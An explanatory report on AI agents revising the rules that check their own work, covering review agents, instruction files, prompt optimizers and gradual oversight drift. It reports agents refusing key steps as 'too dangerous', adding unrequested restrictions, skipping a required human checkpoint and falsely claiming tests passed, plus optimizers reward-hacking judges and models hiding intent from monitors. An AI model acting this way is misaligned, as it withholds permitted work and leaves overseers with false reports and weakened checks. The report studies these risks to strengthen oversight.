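# Risks when AI agents help revise the rules of their own oversight

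## How AI agents come to revise the rules that check their work

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing code, running programs, reviewing contracts or handling mail. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier systems because they pursue goals by acting, while a chatbot only answers. The paper's running example is an agent that sorts and answers a research-group lead's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply before it went out, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save her.

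Organizations check agents largely by rule. A process rule is any written or coded rule that determines how an agent's work is checked, such as a prompt, a checklist item, a permission, an alert threshold or a condition that code must meet before it is added to the product. Process rules belong to the harness, which is everything around a model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, permissions and checks. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) is a study of one person's private set-up. The harness in that set-up has a rule file that every agent loads when it starts, further instructions for particular tasks, a script that inspects commands before they run, and 17 automatic checks on every saved change.

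Such rule files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the most popular. Agents also help write these files. Of the 106,279 recorded changes to them, 24.5% carried a mark left by an AI tool. This figure is rough, because many tools leave no mark and a mark does not show which words the agent wrote.

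When an organization works this way, the agents' work shapes the rules for checking that work. Those checks could weaken over repeated revisions without anyone deciding that they should.

### A checklist and its monthly revision

Suppose a company has a coding agent that writes software changes and a review agent that checks each change against a 20-item list before it can be added to the product. Item 7 requires every change to payment code to come with a test for a failed payment. Both agents leave short notes on what they did. At the end of the month, an agent reads the notes, reports that item 7 led to 30 objections, of which engineers dismissed 26, and proposes applying the item only to changes of more than 50 lines. A manager finds the proposal clear and backed by numbers, and approves it. The review agent starts using the new list the next morning.

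The revision loop has six steps: work, record, analysis, proposed change, approval, and new rule. Agents can take part in every step, and some existing products already use them this way.

The work that AI agents do now includes reviewing code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's review agent was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. The record of agents' work consists of what they write down about it, such as log summaries, incident notes, self-assessments and review comments. Agents can also analyze their past work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites the agent's stored memory accordingly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*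 (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes research systems that go further and propose changes. They diagnose failures from logs, draft edits to the harness, test the edits and deploy the ones that pass. Some use a separate coding model to draft the edits, while in others the model that does the task also patches its own harness.

Practice differs most on whether a person must approve changes. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's set-up, agents may add log entries freely but need the owner's explicit consent to edit any rule or check. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets its review agent Bugbot adopt rules without prior approval, though people can edit or delete them. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot turns developers' reactions into candidate rules, promotes a candidate once enough favourable signals have accumulated, and can disable a rule that draws consistently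 negative ones. Zhao reports that more than 110,000 repositories (project folders with their full history) had switched this on, and that it had produced more than 44,000 rules.

The new rule then reaches the agents, sometimes more directly than through a checklist. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot agents a shared memory, so the agent that reviews code can use what the coding agent learns about a project. Copilot checks each entry against the current code before using it, and entries expire after 28 days. By March, individual subscribers had the feature unless they turned it off, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

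*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, by two Microsoft engineers (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026), describes the published checklist most similar to the 20-item one. Their coding agent runs a checklist on its own work before human reviewers see it, and engineers turn the reviewers' accepted comments into new rules. In four weeks the set grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, and the checklist from nothing to 15 items. Seven of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, four from automated review bots, four from what the paper calls self-discovery and three from errors in production. Each rule has an entry recording the comment or event that prompted it. Such records are unusual. Zarzycki estimates that 74.0% of the directives in agent instruction files give no reason, and that only 10.8% of projects with such files cite an incident or evidence in them. When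 an agent later proposes to delete a rule with no recorded reason, the person who has to approve the deletion cannot look up what the rule was for.

### Why revise the rules at all

The rules that check an agent's work need revision because nobody can write them correctly in advance. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, no list can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Revision can also help prevent repeated mistakes. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty wrote a rule against each of nine kinds of mistake and saw none of them again in 11 working sessions, although they had no comparison group without the rules.

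Good rules can also become outdated. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 agent failures, then replayed five of them on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix that each had prompted. The model finished four of the tasks, and in three of these the old failure did not occur with or without the fix. Only one fix still made a visible difference. Without it, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. The evidence is thin, with three runs per condition, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges that two of the three replays where the failure did not occur cannot show whether the fix is still needed. Meanwhile, the rule text had grown from 4,921 words to 15,122 in six weeks. Old rules can also block harmless work. One safety script blocked an edit merely because the text quoted a forbidden command.

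Trębacz and colleagues observe that agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly check. The logs of how the agents produced it are even longer, so a machine has to do most of the reading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a mixed approach in which language models scan the logs and people read samples. In one of its cases, people who read low-scoring runs discovered that the agent had declined to perform key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". They then wrote a keyword search to find out how common this was.

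That order matters because overseers learn what to ask for by inspecting results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners built automatic checks for a language model's output. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Baum and colleagues base their account of oversight on the same cycle, in which a person specifies the task and its limits, the agent acts, and the person inspects the result and refines the specification.

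The study of the nine practitioners also gives reason for caution. Two of them began by failing any output with an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing what the model tended to produce, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The first standard may have been too strict, or they may have lowered it to match the model's performance. Sociologists call the dangerous form of this lowering "normalization of deviance". The argument from learning also supports inspection by people in particular. For example, the manager who narrowed item 7 had seen none of the 30 objections.

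### What counts as weaker scrutiny

The most direct way to measure whether a check has weakened is by its catch rate, the share of real problems it detects. A check also weakens when it covers less of the work. If item 7 is restricted to changes of more than 50 lines, the review agent remains as effective as before on those changes but no longer applies item 7 to shorter ones.

The remaining way is a loss of independence, which is much harder to measure. A review adds little if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. OpenAI's coding agent and review agent are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer detected known bugs more reliably in human-written code than in the model's own. Pull request authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on wholly agent-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones. The team interprets this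 as similar effectiveness and sees no meaningful weakening so far. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the known bugs were ones that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test excludes any bug that both generations of the model overlook.

A lower catch rate may be a reasonable choice. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for a lower false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable work that a check wrongly flags), reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. That decision was deliberate and documented. Oversight drift, by contrast, is a change in how much oversight catches that results from many small rule changes and that nobody decided on as a whole. If a check starts with a catch rate of 80% and each monthly revision lowers that rate by 2% of its current value, the rate falls to about 63% after a year, even though no single revision lowers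 it by as much as two percentage points.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports a similar problem at the level of individual steps in a software project. The team was building a grading system in which a person must accept or override every grade the AI gives. In the team's own work, however, stopping for a person's decision was a preference for the coding assistant rather than a requirement, and the assistant went past that point without any single step looking like the violation.

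Organizations often watch the number of alerts, which is easy to count but can't show on its own how well a check is working. The expected number of alerts is the number of changes with a real problem times the catch rate, plus the number without one times the false-alarm rate. In an invented example with rounded figures, a check reviews 1,000 changes a month, 100 of them with a real problem, and raises 125 alerts. The count then falls to 95, and at least four different histories could explain the drop.

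| What happened | Changes with a problem | Share reviewed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100% | 80% | 5% | 125 | 20 |
| The coding agent makes fewer mistakes | 60 | 100% | 80% | 5% | 95 | 12 |
| The check raises fewer false alarms | 100 | 100% | 80% | 1.7% | 95 | 20 |
| The check covers less work | 100 | 76% | 80% | 5% | 95 | 39 |
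| The check detects less | 100 | 100% | 50% | 5% | 95 | 50 |

Counting only the correct alerts does not fix the measure, because the count is nearly the same when the coding agent improves (48 of the 95 alerts) as when the check deteriorates (50). Counts of recorded failures have a related problem, since they also depend on how much effort goes into looking for failures. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger, outdated documentation accounts for 48 of 118 failures, but 35 of those 48 were recorded on a single day, after two thorough audits.

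The last column distinguishes the histories, and filling it in requires knowing about problems that the check did not report. One method is to run the check on material with known errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this with a monthly AI audit of the documentation, using 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted ones. The best of three models found about half of the real ones per run, although at least 93% of what any run reported was correct. The same model found 80% of the planted errors, so a test using only planted errors would have overstated how well it finds real ones.

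The other method is for people to re-examine a sample of the work that passed, but the sample may contain too few defects to show whether the check has deteriorated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. In the invented company, a person who rereads 50 unflagged changes can expect to find about one problem before the check deteriorates and about three afterward. Chance alone could easily produce that difference in any one month.

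### Three possible causes

If the catch rate has fallen after a year of revisions, one possible cause is honest error in the records. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some coding agents wrote "all tests pass" without a matching check. If notes like that reach the monthly analysis, a checklist item about testing looks redundant, and a conscientious analyst, human or AI, will propose dropping it. Mistakes in a rule file can spread. The same paper reports an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence brought most of those choices back into line with the code, so the damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it.

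Even when the records are accurate, the rules can get worse if the organization selects them by a faulty measure. Cursor, for example, judges Bugbot by the share of reported bugs that developers resolve before the change goes in, which rose from 52% to 78%. Zhao treats the unresolved bugs as false positives, but a developer may leave a real bug alone because of a deadline or plan to fix it later. A rule that finds such bugs scores poorly and may be switched off. The measure also omits bugs that Bugbot never reported. Zhao reports that Bugbot now finds more bugs as well, and its learned rules draw partly on human reviewers' comments about things it missed, though that signal depends on people continuing to review.

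This selection can happen without bad intent. Even if the proposals were random, a filter that favors fewer flags would let through the rules that flag less. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to track is called reward hacking. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage so the agent under test cannot alter them. This protects against tampering but does not fix a flawed measure.

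The remaining possible cause is the agent itself, which Baum and colleagues note may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal set out. For instance, training that rewards finished tasks might lead a model to favour rules that make tasks easier to finish, and a model with goals of its own would have further reasons to prefer lighter checks. A human counterpart is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees. Evidence on this cause is the hardest to get. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that their model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but concede that no clean direct measurement exists.

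The proposal to narrow item 7 is compatible with all three explanations and would probably be worded the same way under each, so an investigator would have to check the evidence behind it. If the 26 dismissals in the notes do not match what engineers actually replied, the record is wrong. If they match, but the engineers dismissed valid objections because of a deadline, the mistake lies in counting dismissals as errors. The agent itself becomes suspect if the records and the measure are both sound and its proposals still lean further towards less checking of its own work than those of a person or an unrelated model with the same evidence.

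## Two codebases in which agents write the rules

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started building a software product on the condition that no person would write any of its code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all of it. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the product reached about a million lines in five months and had hundreds of users inside the company. Three engineers guided roughly 1,500 pull requests to completion, and the team has since grown to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

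The condition extended to the project's process rules. Codex wrote the first AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file for agents. It also wrote the linters (programs that scan code for forbidden patterns), the evaluation harnesses, the review comments and replies, and the configuration of the automatic checks that run on each proposed change. It wrote the tests too, so agent-written tests become the baseline for later reviews. The engineers choose what to work on, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the outcome. In a later interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo added that a person still prepares each release and must approve a short test of the app before it reaches users.

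### From a failure to a rule

When Codex fails at something, the engineers ask what it lacked, such as a tool, a guardrail or documentation, and have Codex add it to the repository. In the interview, Lopopolo gives the example of an alert that goes off because some code has no timeout (a limit on how long it waits for a reply). Lopopolo tells Codex to add the timeout and, in the same message, to change the reliability documentation to require timeouts on all network calls. Coding agents then receive the rule as they work, and the team can write a test based on it or give it to a review agent. When documentation is not enough, the team turns the rule into a linter check and puts instructions in the error message for the agent to fix the violation.

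A person chose the remedy in that example, and Codex only wrote it up. The team also has a process that involves less human judgement, in which it collects the logs of everyone's Codex sessions and runs agents over them daily to find improvements, which then go back into the repository. Some research systems, such as Self-Harness, test an edit before adopting it, but Lopopolo does not describe any such test for new rules.

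One interviewer objected that a rule written after a single incident applies everywhere, including to cases that deserve an exception. Lopopolo answered that the prompts allow agents to push back. That helps with clumsy rules, but it also lets agents judge when a rule that binds them should not apply.

### Review among agents

Before a change is merged, Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they all approve. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and by the time of the interview they did most of their reviewing after the merge. Lopopolo compares their role to leading 500 engineers, where the leader reads a sample of the code to learn which teams need help.

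At first the review agents had too much power. The coding agent gave in to every comment, and some changes never settled. So the team told the review agents to lean towards merging and leave out low-priority comments, and it let the coding agent postpone or reject feedback. Both prompt edits make it easier for a change to pass. They may have been sensible, since endless small objections aren't useful. But Lopopolo gives no figure for how many problems the review agents missed because they leaned towards merging.

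The project also has few conditions that can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later and lets the change proceed. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, and that in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," but concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

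How well the argument holds depends on the error. If a button stops working, a colleague complains and an agent repairs it the same day. The correction is easy because somebody noticed the fault and nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. An internal product with a human-approved release meets both conditions fairly well. One of them fails when customer data leaks, which can't be undone, or when a fault is too subtle for any reviewer to recognize. Errors in process rules need particular care because a linter that wrongly permits something will keep permitting it in every later change.

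OpenAI's own researchers are more cautious about relying on review by agents. Trębacz and colleagues start from the premise that code-writing systems can't be assumed to be trustworthy or correct. They treat automated review as one of several monitors, alongside those that track a model's reasoning and actions. Lopopolo's team has other safeguards, including linters and tests of the code's structure, but Codex wrote those too.

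Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, so poor code spreads. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. Then they wrote a set of "golden principles" and set background agents to look for code that departs from them and propose repairs, most of which take a person less than a minute to review. This helps keep the code in line with the principles, but it would not reveal a gradual weakening of the principles themselves, because the agents check code against the current version.

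Lopopolo reports no measure of how well the reviews work, such as a catch rate at any point or a count of defects that surfaced after merging. The number of pull requests per engineer rose as the team grew, which would be consistent with better, unchanged or worse review. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that the measures Lopopolo describes mostly keep the code maintainable, and that verification that the product does what it should is missing. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her criticism about verification is slightly too strong, since Codex does operate the app, reproduce reported bugs and record a video of each fix working. But Lopopolo gives no results for those checks either.

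### What a written rule adds to a review

OpenAI has tested the narrower question of whether a review agent catches more when it has a project's own rules. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a test on changes with known rule violations, mixed with safe changes the reviewer should leave alone. Review agents that had the rules found 98% of the violations they were supposed to report, compared with 58.3% for the baseline.

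An example from Codex's own code shows where the gain comes from. One of its programs sends a notification that its developers have marked as experimental, but another product, Codex Cloud, already relies on it. If someone renamed the notification, the code would still compile and the edit would look like tidying, but Codex Cloud would stop receiving the message. A reviewer who sees only the changed line has no way to know that Codex Cloud depends on the notification, so it helps that a sentence in AGENTS.md records this.

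The Codex team wrote that sentence. Srikanth does not say who wrote the rules in the test, so the 98% is evidence for written rules in general but doesn't show whether agents write equally good ones. It also covers only mistakes that somebody had already thought to prohibit. A reviewer with a list of mistakes to look for should find more of them, but might look less carefully for other problems. Srikanth's team examined whether the reviewer still caught ordinary bugs and left clean changes alone. Those results would show whether the rules had made it worse at either, but Srikanth gives no figures for them, only a warning that broad instructions "could easily create noise."

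Srikanth recommends trying a new rule on a change that should trigger it, a similar but safe change and an unrelated one. Any team could easily run this test on an agent's proposal. Srikanth also advises teams to narrow or remove rules that keep producing noise, which is reasonable as long as someone confirms that the objections were mistaken. The agent that wanted to narrow item 7 of the invented company's checklist was following much the same advice. Srikanth presents the review agent as an extra reviewer, while tests and required approvals still handle enforcement. Lopopolo's team, by contrast, requires no human approval before a merge.

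### Thirty days of added restrictions

In Lopopolo's project, the known changes to the review prompts made them more permissive. spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026) describes a small operator whose agents made their rules stricter. The agents share a prompt made of fragments, which every agent loads when it starts and can edit. Over 30 days they made dozens of additions, all of them restrictions, and no edit removed a restriction. One agent wrote that technology choices are human decisions, a rule the founder had never asked for. Another, after a bad change, added a rule against modifying the automatic checks without a formal decision first. Six successive edits tightened the rules against cascades.

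The operator blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. This training supposedly leaves every agent inclined to think it should have done less. When such an agent edits the prompt, that inclination becomes a rule for all the others. Each edit had a plausible local reason, and because every agent starts without memory of earlier sessions, none noticed the edits accumulating until one read the full history of changes.

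Two agents then proposed different remedies. One wanted an approval gate, which would require a decision before every edit to the shared prompt. This would slow down all edits but stop restrictions that nobody had thought through. The other objected that a gate would not solve the problem, which was that an agent reading the prompt could not tell, without searching old versions, which rules came from the founder and which ones agents had added. It proposed provenance labels, with a gate only for the founder's rules. The operator chose the labels. Each fragment is now marked as written by the founder or added by agents, and a protected set of fragments can change only after an explicit decision.

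This is one operator's report about its own system, on a site that invites readers to set up their own group of agents. It gives a few examples but no counts beyond "dozens", does not state whether the additions slowed after the fix, and does not test the training explanation.

Larger studies suggest that much of the growth has a more ordinary cause. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in agent instruction files from 1,867 software projects. The average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime. People and agents rarely removed instructions one by one. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, after which the files grew again. Chakrabarti argues that adding an instruction is always easy, while deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and that knowledge fades. An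 instruction's chance of deletion falls as it ages, whereas it should rise if maintainers mostly deleted outdated rules.

Chakrabarti also tested the idea in an experiment where one model maintained a prompt for another, given only vague reports of which hidden requirements the second model had failed to meet. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211% larger than the reference version. When the maintaining model could write comments explaining why it had added each instruction and read them later, the excess was 1.4%. Both kinds of prompt met 44% of the requirements. Without comments, the excess rose with model capability, from 68% for the weakest of three Claude models to 572% for the strongest.

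Lost reasons explain why rules stay, but not why every new rule in the operator's prompt was a restriction. Training could explain that, and so could the habit of writing rules after something has gone wrong, when the obvious response is to forbid it. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) counted section headings added to or removed from 448 instruction files and sorted them into 16 topics. Additions outnumbered deletions in every topic. They made up 83% of changes to sections of dos and don'ts, compared with 80% of changes overall, so the tendency to add rather than delete was only slightly stronger for prohibitions. Headings are a crude measure, and the study did not separate human edits from agents'. To test the training explanation properly, researchers would need to give people and differently trained models the same failures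 and compare the rules they write.

Chakrabarti's findings also bear on the choice between a gate and labels. The operator's labels record who wrote a rule but not why, and a later editor needs the reason to delete the rule safely. Labels by author may also mislead. The restriction on changing the automatic checks came from an agent, so it gets the less authoritative label, even though it protects oversight and followed a real failure. Unless the operator put it in the protected set, another agent can remove it quickly. False reasons are dangerous too. When Chakrabarti's maintaining models were given comments from a different task, their prompts shrank just as far but met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automated removal. That exclusion would be worth adding to the operator's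 system.

### Whether more rules mean more scrutiny

Lopopolo's team tried putting everything into one large AGENTS.md but gave up. The file took up room in the agent's context (the text a model can consider at once) that was needed for the task and the code. So many instructions were marked as important that agents could not tell which ones mattered. The rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining them, and a single block of text was hard to check automatically. The team cut the file to about 100 lines that point to separate documents, and automatic checks now test whether those documents are current and properly linked. Lopopolo gives no numbers for the failure, but more rules did not produce better control in that project.

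In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar directly measured the effect of such files. They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of real software problems, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each agent worked without a file and with one written by a model, and on the new tasks also with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

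| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 percentage points | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2 percentage points | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4 percentage points | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The agents did act on the instructions. They used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and with a file present they ran more tests and read more code. The model-written files seem mainly to have repeated the project's existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed that documentation, the same files raised success by 2.7%.

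Later work suggests the same. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two newer agents on 17 tasks and found no measurable effect on correctness, though so small a study could easily have missed a moderate one. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that used the same model with 35 releases of a harness. Across those releases, the text the model processed per task grew by more than 70%, with no significant gain in problems solved.

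These studies test rules for the agent doing the work and measure whether it finishes the task, not how many faults a reviewer catches, so they don't contradict Srikanth's result. They do show that the number of rules doesn't reliably indicate how much checking happens. In Gloaguen's study, the files led to more testing. In one of Khatri's three projects, an added instruction reduced the broadest check. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, and Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the warning in its prompt, compared with 3.7 times without it. That may have been efficient, since Claude ran targeted tests instead.

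Gloaguen and colleagues also deleted one kind of section at a time from the model-written files and repeated the tasks with GPT-5.2. Without the section on running tests, the cost per task fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and the success rate did not change significantly on either. An organization that revised its rules based only on success and cost would delete that section. The researchers could tell that success had held up because they had their own tests, which the agent never saw. In ordinary work, people often find out that a change is broken from the agent's own tests, so the same deletion could cut costs and let more faults through without lowering the recorded success rate.

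## A contract-review system whose optimizer deleted correct rules

In an experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the section on running tests. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a production case in which a prompt optimizer deleted correct rules from a contract-review agent's instructions because the agent scored better without them. A prompt optimizer repeatedly rewrites a prompt, tests each version and keeps the ones that score best, so analysis, proposal and approval can all happen without a person. A full round took fourteen minutes on the largest of Wahi's test sets.

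### How a prompt optimizer works

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such optimizer in detail. The optimizer, also called GEPA, needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the results, and it reserves some of the tasks for comparing versions. It runs the prompt on a few examples and collects what the model wrote, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model reads this, works out which instructions may have caused the failures and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then runs the new version on the same examples. If the score improves, GEPA adds the version to a pool and tests it on the reserved tasks. Each new round starts from a version that leads on at least one reserved task, so a prompt that does unusually well on a single task can still be developed further. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the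 best average score on the reserved tasks.

In one example, a one-line instruction to produce a search query grew into a long set of instructions, including a warning against merely paraphrasing the user's question. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, using up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

That is a strong result when the score is reliable, as it is for maths problems with known answers. No simple calculation can measure how well an agent explains a contract violation, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against written criteria. The optimizer cannot independently detect the judge's errors.

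Wahi ran such loops for several months in 2026 on ten sets of test cases, nine of legal and commercial documents and one of software. One kind of loop rewrote the prompts that tell the reviewing agents what to flag. These prompts resemble the invented company's 20-item checklist, except that the agents apply them to contracts, not to another agent's work. A separate loop rewrote a judge's prompt.

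### Four incidents

In an early version of the judge loop, the judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and its ratings differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average. The optimizer replaced all of the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge answered in prose that contained no ratings. The software that read its answers treated this as an error and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell to 0.92, and the selection step selected the prompt without criteria. According to Wahi, only a human audit caught the problem.

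A constant rating can beat a useful judge on this measure. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that is always one point too generous gives 3, 4, 4 and 5, so its average error is 1 even though it ranks the codebases perfectly. A judge that rates everything 3 has an average error of only 0.5, even though it can't tell the codebases apart. *AutoRefine* (2026), which describes a similar loop for judges of code changes, uses a measure that would have exposed the empty prompt. The measure corrects for agreement expected by chance, so a judge that always gives the most common verdict scores zero or slightly below.

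The optimizer deleted correct rules because of a wrong label. Human reviewers had recorded whether each contract clause was a violation and added a comment. A program converted these records into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, whatever the comment said. It labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the flag as an error to fix and removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt.

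The original error in the records was unintentional. In a one-off evaluation it would have produced one wrong result, but here it changed how the agent would review every later contract.

In the third incident, the optimizer exploited a weakness in a judge. The judge compared the agent's explanation of each violation with the human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer added an instruction to the agent's prompt to put every explanation inside a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. This is reward hacking through a prompt, without tampering with files or tests.

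Some of that rise may have been justified, because the judge had been rejecting correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement but gave different reasons, and the judge failed the agent. The old figure was therefore probably too low and the new one too high. The sets used to score explanations also have only 9 to 19 cases each.

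In the fourth incident, Wahi tried and failed to correct a code judge that was too lenient. For example, the judge gave a robustness score of 4 out of 5 to a service that never released the memory it used, while an expert gave it 1. The attempt took six rounds, and Wahi tested each version on 54 codebases.

| Round | Prompt | Exact agreement | Codebases in agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
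| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in servers | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last round helped much. It left the rubric's wording unchanged but made the judge write its explanation before its score. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes first can influence the score, while one that comes afterward is written to justify it. Wahi concludes that the judge may ignore a rubric, which is only advice, but has no choice about a fixed output order.

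The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The improvement over the original prompt was three codebases out of 54, and each round was run only once. People had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to match their scores supplied the other 39 reference scores. The final prompt reached 80% agreement on a tuning set of 15 codebases, which implies about 41% on the rest.

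### When the score rises and quality falls

A second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), gives these failures a common form. Let *x* be a case, *y* the system's output for it, *R* the real value of that output and *R̂* the score the evaluator gives it. True quality *J* is the average of *R* over cases and outputs, and the measured score *Ĵ* is the average of *R̂*. If *t* numbers the rounds of revision, the optimizer has gone too far when

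*Ĵ*ₜ₊₁ > *Ĵ*ₜ while *J*ₜ₊₁ < *J*ₜ.

The deleted tax rules fit this condition, and so does the empty rubric if *J* stands for how well the judge distinguishes good code from bad. In the third incident, *Ĵ* rose while the agent's ability to find defects stayed the same, and Wahi counts this as reward hacking too. The optimizer has access only to *Ĵ*, so someone has to estimate *J* separately, for instance through expert review or tests the optimizer had no part in, and those estimates can also be wrong.

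An evaluator's errors don't always mislead an optimizer. If *R̂* equals *R* plus a constant, it still ranks any two versions correctly. The judge that always rated one point too high would be safe to use for choosing better code, even though its average error was twice that of the constant rating. Errors mislead the optimizer when the evaluator overrates something the optimizer can produce more of.

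Limiting the size of each edit gives only partial protection. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs. The system produces one of them half the time, and the evaluator scores it 0.9 out of 1 even though it is worthless. A limited adjustment that favours this output raises the measured score from 0.75 to 0.87 but lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The numbers are invented, so they don't measure how often real prompts fail this way. The example shows that a modest change can sharply reduce quality when the evaluator already overrates an output the system often produces.

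A limit on each edit also allows oversight drift, because it doesn't limit the total change. Wahi recommends recording the cumulative change and, where possible, testing behaviour on a separate set of cases.

### When the evaluator changes too

In the tax and explanation incidents, the judge and labels stayed the same while the agent's prompt adapted to them. Organizations that use agents to revise their process rules have a harder problem, because the evaluator changes as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-adaptation. Developers repair the evaluator, the system adapts to the repaired version, and the same pressure may produce another exploit. The paper cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect cheating from coding models' written reasoning. When training began to reward the models for satisfying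 the monitor, the models learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

Co-adaptation also makes progress harder to measure. If an agent's pass rate rises from 70% to 80% under an unchanged judge, the organization can at least recheck a sample of the new passes. If the judge has changed too, the two figures are no longer comparable, since the work may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Co-adaptation can also contaminate the evidence for the next repair. If Wahi's team had calibrated a new judge on the agent's keyword-filled explanations, for example, the judge might have learned to treat the boilerplate as a normal part of an explanation.

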